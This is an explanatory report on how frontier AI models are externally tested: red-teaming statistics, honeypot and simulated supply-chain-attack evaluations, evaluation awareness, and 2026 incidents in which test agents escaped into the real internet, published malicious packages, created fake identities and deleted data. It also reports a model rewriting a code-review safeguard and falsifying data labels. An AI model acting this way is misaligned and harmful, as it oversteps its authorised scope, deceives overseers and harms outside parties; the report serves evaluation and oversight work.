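The small team in the invented example could defend a statement like this: "Two specialists with ordinary accounts spent 80 hours attacking this version with these safeguards switched on, and found no attack that got usable answers to 40 or more of these 50 requests."

If a team finds no serious failure in *t* hours, and its chance of finding one is the same in every hour, it can be 95 per cent confident that finding one takes more than about *t*/3 hours on average. Eighty hours without a serious failure therefore support a claim that the average is more than about 27 hours. Supporting a claim of 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 such hours, nearly all the hours the large team had. Even then, the figure would apply only to attackers with similar skills, methods and access. The assumption of a constant chance is also generous, because a team that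 has run out of ideas learns little from another hundred hours.

A clean report goes out of date as quickly as other test results, so AISI asks for a retesting plan before the developer decides that its safeguards are sufficient. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) gives an example of a safety case built on such results.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these results applies to a model whose weights (the numbers in its file) are public, because users can easily remove its safeguards. The developer cannot suspend users' accounts or repair the copies they already have, so a red team that finds a weakness after release can warn people but cannot get it fixed. The relevant test is therefore what the model can do after a serious effort to remove its safeguards.

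Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, and this safeguard remains in place when users download the model. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight models of proteins, but would not necessarily survive further training by a user. Testers would therefore have to attempt that further training, with as much data and computing power as the attackers they are worried about would have, and then measure the model's capabilities again.

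Open models also limit how long the safeguards on closed ones can help. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, even perfect safeguards on a new closed model would keep its cyber abilities from attackers for only about half a year. AISI calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the new abilities to find and fix weaknesses before attackers gain the same abilities.

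## Testing how a model behaves when left to act

Unlike red teamers, who act as malicious users and look for a way past the safeguards, testers running a propensity evaluation give a model an ordinary goal and the tools to pursue it. They then count how often it exceeds its instructions, deceives someone or causes damage. The probability that a model misbehaves varies with the situation, so the measured rate depends on which situations the testers choose.

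### Building a situation and judging what happens

A scenario needs a task, some tools, a limit on what the model may do and a temptation to go beyond it. Often the temptation is to get around an obstacle. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model gets an access-denied error while doing office work, and testers check whether it stops or looks for a way around the error. In another, it attempts extremely hard hacking exercises, while a second, easier flag sits in a part of the test infrastructure it isn't allowed to attack. Testers call a planted temptation like this a honeypot.

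*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate test that AISI built for Astra. It looks for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, with guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour. In each, Astra faces a difficult hacking exercise with a named target, earlier attempts have failed, and somebody seems to have left the internet connection on by accident. Most scenarios start in the middle of the exercise, with a summary of the work supposedly done so far. Agents on long tasks routinely continue from such summaries, and starting there saves the testers from running the whole exercise.

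Another model, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulates everything in the scenario, including the computers, websites and people that Astra deals with. This simulator can go back to correct its mistakes. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (the programs that normally block such activity) switched off.

Language models then judged the transcripts, using instructions that researchers had refined and checked against their own readings. The researchers also sorted the runs by hand into the stages of an attack. Looking up the maintainer of an outside project, or writing malicious code without sending it, affects nobody outside the exercise, but creating a fake identity, misleading a human reviewer or delivering the code would affect outsiders if the scenario were real.

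Astra reached the delivery stage in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Astra's figure would have been higher if AISI had also counted fake identities, because many runs ended when the model got stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA while trying to open an account.

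Judges also need a rule for what counts as permission. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour in early testing, Astra asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. AISI counted the attacks as unsanctioned, which was reasonable because in some of these runs Astra had noted in its reasoning that the reply was automated. A more lenient judge might have blamed the reply instead.

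### The same two models in opposite order

When OpenAI released Astra, it claimed that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests support that claim, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Astra in AISI's test.

| Tester | Situation | What counts as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Office work, blocked by a warning or restriction | Looking for a way round | 64% | 19% |
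| OpenAI | Very hard hacking exercises with a honeypot | A substantial attack on the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Workplace software, no written policy on asking first | Any harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI | The same, with a written policy | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| AISI | Very hard hacking exercises with a simulated internet | Delivering malicious code to an outside project | 6.3% | 29.2% |

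The honeypot test and AISI's test both set hard hacking exercises with the safeguards off, but they offer different temptations. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match the honeypot, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions. Astra may have learned a restraint towards test infrastructure that does not extend to a stranger's software project. Skill also affects the result, because an attack through an outside project takes many steps and a weaker model may fail before it reaches the stage that counts. Sol's attacks on the honeypot suggest that its 6.3 per cent in AISI's test does not reflect general restraint.

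Small changes to the wording of a model's instructions can affect its behavior as much as the choice of model. AISI repeated its ten most provocative scenarios with one extra sentence in the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Astra then took unsanctioned actions in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. In OpenAI's workplace tests, a written policy on when to ask for confirmation more than halved Sol's rate. A test report that omits the exact instructions therefore leaves out much of what produced the rate.

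The simulation can also change the result. OpenAI's account of Astra, published on 3 September, included an earlier AISI count of misbehaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. AISI later made the simulation more realistic and published the 29.2 per cent figure. AISI may not have defined misbehaviour in exactly the same way for both counts, so realism may not explain the whole rise.

AISI's result shows that Astra will sometimes attempt such an attack in a simulation without being asked. The percentage comes from scenarios AISI wrote, with the normal safeguards off, so it is a poor guide to how often customers would see the behaviour. OpenAI likewise says that its result of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real settings. Such findings can still affect a release. OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found problems with staying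 in scope, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

### Faults too rare to meet in a test

Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs on average. Testers would have about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999<sup>1000</sup>) of missing this behaviour in 1,000 independent runs, but a million uses would produce about 100 cases. Testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At the $10 average that AISI paid for its cyber runs, that would cost about $300,000 for one version of one model.

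Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had also stopped at 100 runs with Astra, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsified labels.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. In one of these turns, Astra rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live, so that it could publish code from an unreviewed branch. A gap as wide as 34 to 73 would very rarely occur by chance. With only 1,000 tasks, OpenAI could have expected about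 one flag per model, which would have shown almost nothing about which model misbehaved less often.

When the behaviour is rare, even a low error rate can make most of the judge's flags false. Suppose a judge catches all the real cases but also wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. In a million runs with 100 real cases, it would raise about 1,100 flags, and only about one in eleven would be genuine. A person or a second program then has to read the flagged transcripts. Anthropic did this when it searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests and attacked somebody. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about.

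Testers can raise their chances by concentrating on situations that provoke misbehaviour, as AISI did. They then need a second number to say anything about ordinary use:

harmful acts per million uses = 1,000,000 × (share of uses that resemble the test) × (rate in the test)

If one use in 1,000 resembled AISI's scenarios, and Astra behaved there as it did in the test, a million uses would produce about 290 attempted attacks. If only one use in a million resembled them, there would be one attempt in every three or four million uses. AISI measured the last factor in the formula, but nobody has published a good estimate of the share of uses that resemble its scenarios. Anthropic likewise says of its own tests that it does not know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, arise in practice.

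Some faults also take a long time to appear. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The company had reviewed the behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before using it more widely internally, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only in the monitored use that followed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes from this that testing before deployment is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. Monitoring in use is also more likely to catch rare faults, because it covers far more runs than any test, and those runs come from real situations. However, some of the harm may happen before anyone notices it.

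### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations depend on a model behaving in tests as it would in use. The Network calls this external validity and notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, directly threatens external validity.

The error can go in either direction. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes it look safer than it is. A model may also do something harmful because it has concluded that the people and computers around it are fake. The test may then exaggerate the danger, unless the model would also mistake real people and computers for fake ones.

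When asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, could tell test scenarios from real use. The Opus version was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention unprompted that it might be in a test. Testers have since published rates for several newer models. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, and OpenAI published the others.

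| Model | Setting | Runs that showed awareness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's behavioural tests | About 29% | Internal activity, with nothing in the written reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% | Written reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 41.1% | Written reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at maximum effort | 50.6% | Written reasoning |
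| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | 2.8% | Written reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% | Written reasoning |
| Several models | The original coding tasks, in real use | 0.76% | Written reasoning |

The rates depend on the setting as much as on the model. The last row provides a baseline, showing that models occasionally suspect a test when they are doing real work. Rates based on written reasoning are probably too low, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it. Apollo, which had three days with Astra, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. The same caution applies to the 17 falsified labels in 10,000 runs.

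Evaluators have tried several remedies:

- They make simulations more realistic. AISI gave the model that plays the environment extra tools and more chances to correct errors, because Astra had noticed some of them.
- They reuse real tasks. OpenAI asked a judge to pick the genuine transcript from pairs made up of an original and a replay, and the judge chose Astra's replay 42.6 per cent of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50.
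- They set aside the runs in which a model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this with its coding tasks, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53 per cent in the full set. The comparison cannot remove suspicions that neither model wrote down.
- They change the evidence in front of the model and see whether its actions change.

Anthropic used the last of these on the most serious of its four incidents, in which a model called Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time and without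 the task, were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards interpretations that let it continue. These experiments are stronger evidence than the model's own account, which Anthropic had largely accepted in its first report on the incidents in July.

A similar check does not fully work in a simulation. Anthropic simulated the conditions of the incidents, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Researchers therefore could not tell whether that description was a reasonable inference or a convenient excuse.

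Hiding a test from the model is also difficult. AISI's *Blog* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which an agent inside one of the institute's closed test environments worked out which organisation was running it, despite countermeasures, and inferred the identity of a human operator. Testers still have no reliable way to establish what a model believes is real, or to show that it would behave the same way if it suspected nothing. More capable models will probably notice more of the clues that they are being tested.

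### When a test reaches the real world

A test on the live internet avoids some of these problems, but a model that misbehaves there can harm people who never agreed to take part, as happened several times in 2026.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Help Net Security reports that the agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. The evaluation's exercises came from the same very hard set that OpenAI later used for its honeypot test.

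AISI had its own incident two weeks later, which its *Incident Report* describes. The institute was comparing an old simulated network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had not prohibited the agents from using the internet for attacks or from deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible to solve without going beyond its task.

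AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases because people were alert.

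Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and Sol in 1 of 35. The usual confidence intervals do not apply to these rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left public notes and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. Some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour. AISI's disclosure on 4 August was one of two that day. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another independent tester also found cases.

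Anthropic's four incidents began with a simpler mistake. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the evaluation partner's test environments were connected to the internet. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. It then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name, then downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

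Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted behaviour this severe. The company had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added one. Souly and colleagues likewise based their test of Astra on recent incidents, including AISI's own. Basing tests on past incidents is a sensible way to check for known faults, but AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question.

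### Containment, notification and liability

Any duty to test dangerous abilities would lead to more of these exercises, often with the safeguards off. In July, AISI relied on general security monitoring, which detected traffic leaving through an anonymity network. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also plans to check that each exercise has a legitimate solution.

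These precautions can fail too. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, in a later AISI test with the internet off, a configuration error gave two OpenAI models more access to the simulated network than the researchers intended. The error did no damage outside the test. But Anthropic's incidents also began with a configuration error, which is a good reason for someone other than the test environment's builder to check it for ways out before a model is run in it. For the same reason, an agreement that requires testing would also need to require containment.

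Containment can also undermine a test by making it less realistic. Disconnecting the network protects outsiders but removes the setting in which the behaviour appeared, and a simulated internet gives the model more clues that its environment isn't real. Governments that require both realism and safety would have to say which takes priority when a test cannot provide both.

Testers can report an incident only once they have noticed it. AISI's agents had been active for up to three days before the alert, after which staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. A notification deadline that starts when the tester becomes aware of an incident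 would have allowed that seven-month delay. To prevent such delays, a duty to notify would have to come with a duty to review transcripts within a fixed time.

Testers also need to know in advance whom to notify. AISI told GitHub, the platform where its agent had acted, before publishing its report. It worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind and to warn the users the agent had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and began working with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. If a tester in one country damages a company in another, that company's government will probably expect to be told too.

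Liability is harder to assign because several parties contribute to each incident. In AISI's case, a British government body chose the settings, and American companies supplied the models and let it switch off their filters. In Anthropic's case, an outside partner built the faulty environment, and Anthropic ran its own models in it. A software maintainer who suffered a loss could reasonably blame any of them, but state immunity might protect a foreign government's institute from a lawsuit. Developers ordered to hand over an unfiltered model will probably want protection against claims for what it does in someone else's test. Small non-profit testers could not pay for serious damage, so a government that relies on them would have to insure them or accept the liability itself. Anthropic already has security requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber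 safeguards.

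## Choosing the version, the moment, the tester and the access

An agreement could require testing and containment but still let the developer choose what to hand over. A frontier model exists in many versions, and outside testers may get one of them for three days before release or spend four months inside the company. These choices limit what testers can find and therefore which claims the test can support.

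### Which version

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Testing an early checkpoint gives outsiders time to prepare and shows how quickly an ability is developing, but later training can add or weaken abilities, so the results may understate or overstate what the released model can do. According to the commentator thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of the model behind Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. That test may therefore have overstated what the released model could do.

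Testing the final model avoids this problem, but that model may exist for only a few days before the planned release date, when a bad result would harm the developer most. Testers can reduce the difficulty by developing their tests on an early checkpoint and repeating the most important ones on the final model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reports that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch.

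Developers can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that teaches a model to refuse, and can switch off the filters around it. Capability evaluations need this version. Tests of the safeguards need the full product, including the tools and software around the model. OpenAI calls these the "harness" and notes that they affect how well a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. CAISI found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent by attacking the product, and a test of the model alone would probably have missed them.

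| Version | What a test of it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Abilities already present, and how fast they are growing | Whatever later training adds or removes |
| Final model without safeguards | What someone could do with it after getting past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| Full product | What users and attackers can get from this product | Abilities that the safeguards hide, and other products built on the same model |

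### When, and what "before deployment" means

Testing during training gives the developer the most freedom to change the model. Kumari makes this point about companies' own evaluations in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, but it also applies to tests by outsiders, who seldom get access so early. The results are provisional because the model is still changing.

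Companies usually use a new model internally before releasing it to the public. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if it never reaches an outside customer. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation, so a test required only before public release can come too late. Testing before internal use would cover this period, but it would delay the developer's own research as well as its sales.

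After release, outsiders can test the real product without asking permission. However, its filters obscure what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave a tester with too few attempts for a reliable result. Testing at this stage may also come too late to prevent harm. Tests then need to be repeated as the product is updated. If a developer changes its product every two weeks, a four-week test will always describe a version that customers no longer use. A practical rule would be to run a short repeat test after small updates and a full one only after larger changes.

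Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how ambiguous "before deployment" can be. Google had signed the Seoul commitments, under which companies assess risks before deployment. On 25 March 2025 it released the model to the public as an "experimental" version without a model card, the document in which developers usually summarise their safety tests. Google said it had tested the model and had not published a card because the release was experimental. It published a short card about three weeks later, updated the model in May and June, and declared it generally available on 17 June.

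In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its checks included testing by AISI and other outsiders.

The two possible dates of deployment are 12 weeks apart. If deployment began on 25 March, people had been using the model for three weeks when Google published an account of its safety, but if it began on 17 June, Google published the account before deployment. Google's reply would be true whether AISI tested the model before or after 25 March, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

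The critics had the better reading of "deployment", since labelling a model "experimental" does not reduce the risk if the public can use it. Their claim of a breach is harder to support, because the Seoul text calls for outside evaluation only "as appropriate", so Google could rely on its own tests. An agreement could avoid this dispute by stating that deployment begins when the model is first used by anyone who is not developing or testing it, including the company's other staff.

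### From no time at all to twenty working days

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found from company disclosures that testers often had far less time. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, no company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 working days. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in the summer of 2025 lasted longer, but that was a series of attacks and repairs rather than one evaluation.

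The table shows what testers can do in each period. The last column is based on the earlier assumption that a team finds an average of one serious failure in the safeguards per 1,000 hours of work, and on a team of five working eight hours a day.

| Time before release | What testers can do | Chance that five people find a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Test the public product after release | None before release |
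| Three days, as Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra | Run tests they already have | 11% |
| One week | Add basic prompting and a search for obvious weaknesses | 18% |
| 20 working days | Design new tests, build scaffolds, repeat runs that failed | 55% |

Charnock and colleagues think that even three weeks is usually too short for testers to design new methods or rerun failed tests. Twenty working days is only one week longer, so the boundary between too little time and enough can't be very sharp. With twenty days, the hypothetical team would still have a 45 per cent chance of missing a serious failure. Doubling the staff would help as much as doubling the days if the work divides easily, as a search for jailbreaks does.

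Some tests do not fit into any of these periods. The laboratory trial in Cambridge took eight weeks of sessions, twice the period in the European code. A team with a finished set of automated tasks may need only a few days, because it can run many copies of the model at once if the developer allows enough requests. It therefore makes sense to set a minimum period for each kind of test rather than a single figure for all of them.

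A longer testing period also has drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to support the testers, may have to postpone a release, and may change the model while they work. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that after 20 working days the version under test may differ too much from the one the public gets.

Reading records also takes time. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR's August report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at OpenAI at first and six in the end. If all three had read for eight hours a day over the six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each of the agents' more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

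### Who does the testing

No tester combines the best knowledge of the model with independence and access to secret information about weapons.

| Tester | Expertise | Independence | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best | Gains from a good result | Usually little |
| Paid third party | Often deep in one field | Relies on the developer for access, and sometimes for money | Only if a government clears its staff |
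| Government institute | Can bring together AI and security specialists | Independent of the developer, but not of its own government | Best placed to get it |
| Rival company | Builds similar models | Gains if it finds faults | Usually little |

Developers still do much of the testing themselves. They can start before anyone else and they know where to look, but they also want to release the model. OpenAI says it brings in outside testers partly to guard against "self-confirmation".

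An outside firm avoids that conflict only if it doesn't depend on the developer in other ways. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A month earlier, Anthropic had chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two firms already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that firms that do other significant business with a developer should not evaluate it. Their objection is sound, because a harsh report could cost such a firm much more than its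 evaluation fee.

Non-profit testers with their own funding are in a stronger position, although a developer can still decline to invite them back. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want other ways of paying auditors. If a public body funded testing from a levy on developers, developers would no longer pay their auditors directly.

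Government institutes don't need the developer's money, and their staff with security clearance can use classified information. Without it, a tester may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct. But clearance rarely extends across borders, so an institute may be unable to show a foreign government why it judged an answer dangerous. Governments can partly solve this problem by testing together.

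#### The British and American institutes

AISI has had much more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the task force that became AISI, which by 2025 had about £66 million a year. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. AISI's annual figure is about eight times as large, though the two figures come from different years and may have changed, and CAISI can call on other federal agencies.

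The difference matters less for automated tests than for tests that involve people. Running AISI's whole set of cyber exercises on one model costs a few thousand dollars. The Cambridge laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, almost a fifth of the American institute's funding for 2024. Specialists' salaries are also a large expense, and companies can usually pay more.

AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to a report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). That is about 15 models a year. CAISI has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the American government narrowed CAISI's mandate to national security, including looking for backdoors (hidden ways of triggering bad behaviour) in AI systems made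 by adversaries.

American demand for government testing has since grown. Trump's voluntary arrangement of June 2026 lets the government test a model for up to 30 days (about 21 working days), which is close to the European standard. The news site Domino Theory reports three criticisms of the plan: the evaluation method is secret, the administration has cut staff at the agencies that would do the work, and the tests cover only closed models. If the cuts include the specialists who design and run the tests, the government could do little testing in the 30 days.

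#### Rivals as testers

A rival company has the skill to test a frontier model and a reason to look hard for problems. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for misalignment and a tendency to make up facts, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports. Both companies published the results.

OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed a formal arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks in September 2026. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), the agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models through an API, the interface that lets programs send requests to a model, and neither would have kept the other's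 data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that the proposal excluded unreleased models and that it was unclear whether the companies had completed the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents. Neither company appears to have announced an agreement since.

Even a completed deal of this kind could not have provided testing before release, because each company would have seen the other's models only once customers had them. Earlier access would reveal a company's plans to its competitor, and two companies that test each other might also be lenient to avoid retaliation. Rivals are probably most useful for checking published claims and for finding faults that a model's own developer has stopped noticing.

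### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more ambitious commitment to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it with "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can observe a model being developed, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. The evaluator could therefore check whether the company keeps its own safety rules, which is impossible to establish by questioning a model.

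Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give METR employee-level access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

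Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. METR is the only one so far in the top tier, which has the most rights. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information than the lowest and can publish subject to redactions.

OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can use some of the internal resources available to OpenAI's researchers, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records.

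| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards or evade control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Talks freely only with approved staff |
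| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | One run, and less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms give assessors much less than employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless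 OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These rules would give employees good reason not to report a problem that management was hiding.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the main job of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomes the projects as useful research by credible groups. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, and who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, are harsher. They argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden. They may have a grievance, but they also know how OpenAI handled an outside investigation.

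OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work and report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the conditions its staff will work under. Readers will therefore at least know about some of the gaps, which they seldom did with earlier private testing.

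By late November, Anthropic had substantially kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had started four limited pilots. METR has since estimated that AI makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Testing a model through an API could not have produced that estimate, because it depends on how the company's staff work.

### What the tester may see

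Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information about it. At the lowest level of access, called black-box, testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals and the ability to train the model further. White-box access opens the model's internal workings to testers.

| What the tester gets | Claim it can support | What stays uncertain |
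|---|---|---|
| Queries to the ordinary product | What users can get from it | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Queries with safeguards off, plus the model's written reasoning | The model can do a task, or fails for a visible reason | Abilities that prompts do not bring out |
| Further training, probabilities of answers, responses of the filters | How much a skilled attacker could draw out, and where the filters are weak | What happens inside the model |
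| Full access to internal activity | Whether the model has hidden abilities or fails on purpose | Whether researchers have interpreted the activity correctly |
| Internal records and staff interviews | What the company trained, tested and decided | Anything that nobody recorded or mentioned |

Deeper access can save testers time, for example by letting them read a model's probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose it would answer "yes" to a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who can only send requests has a 74 per cent chance (0.999<sup>300</sup>) of never seeing that answer in 300 attempts. A tester who can read the probabilities sees the 0.001 after a single request. The advantage is smaller for long tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens and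 the model can succeed in many different ways.

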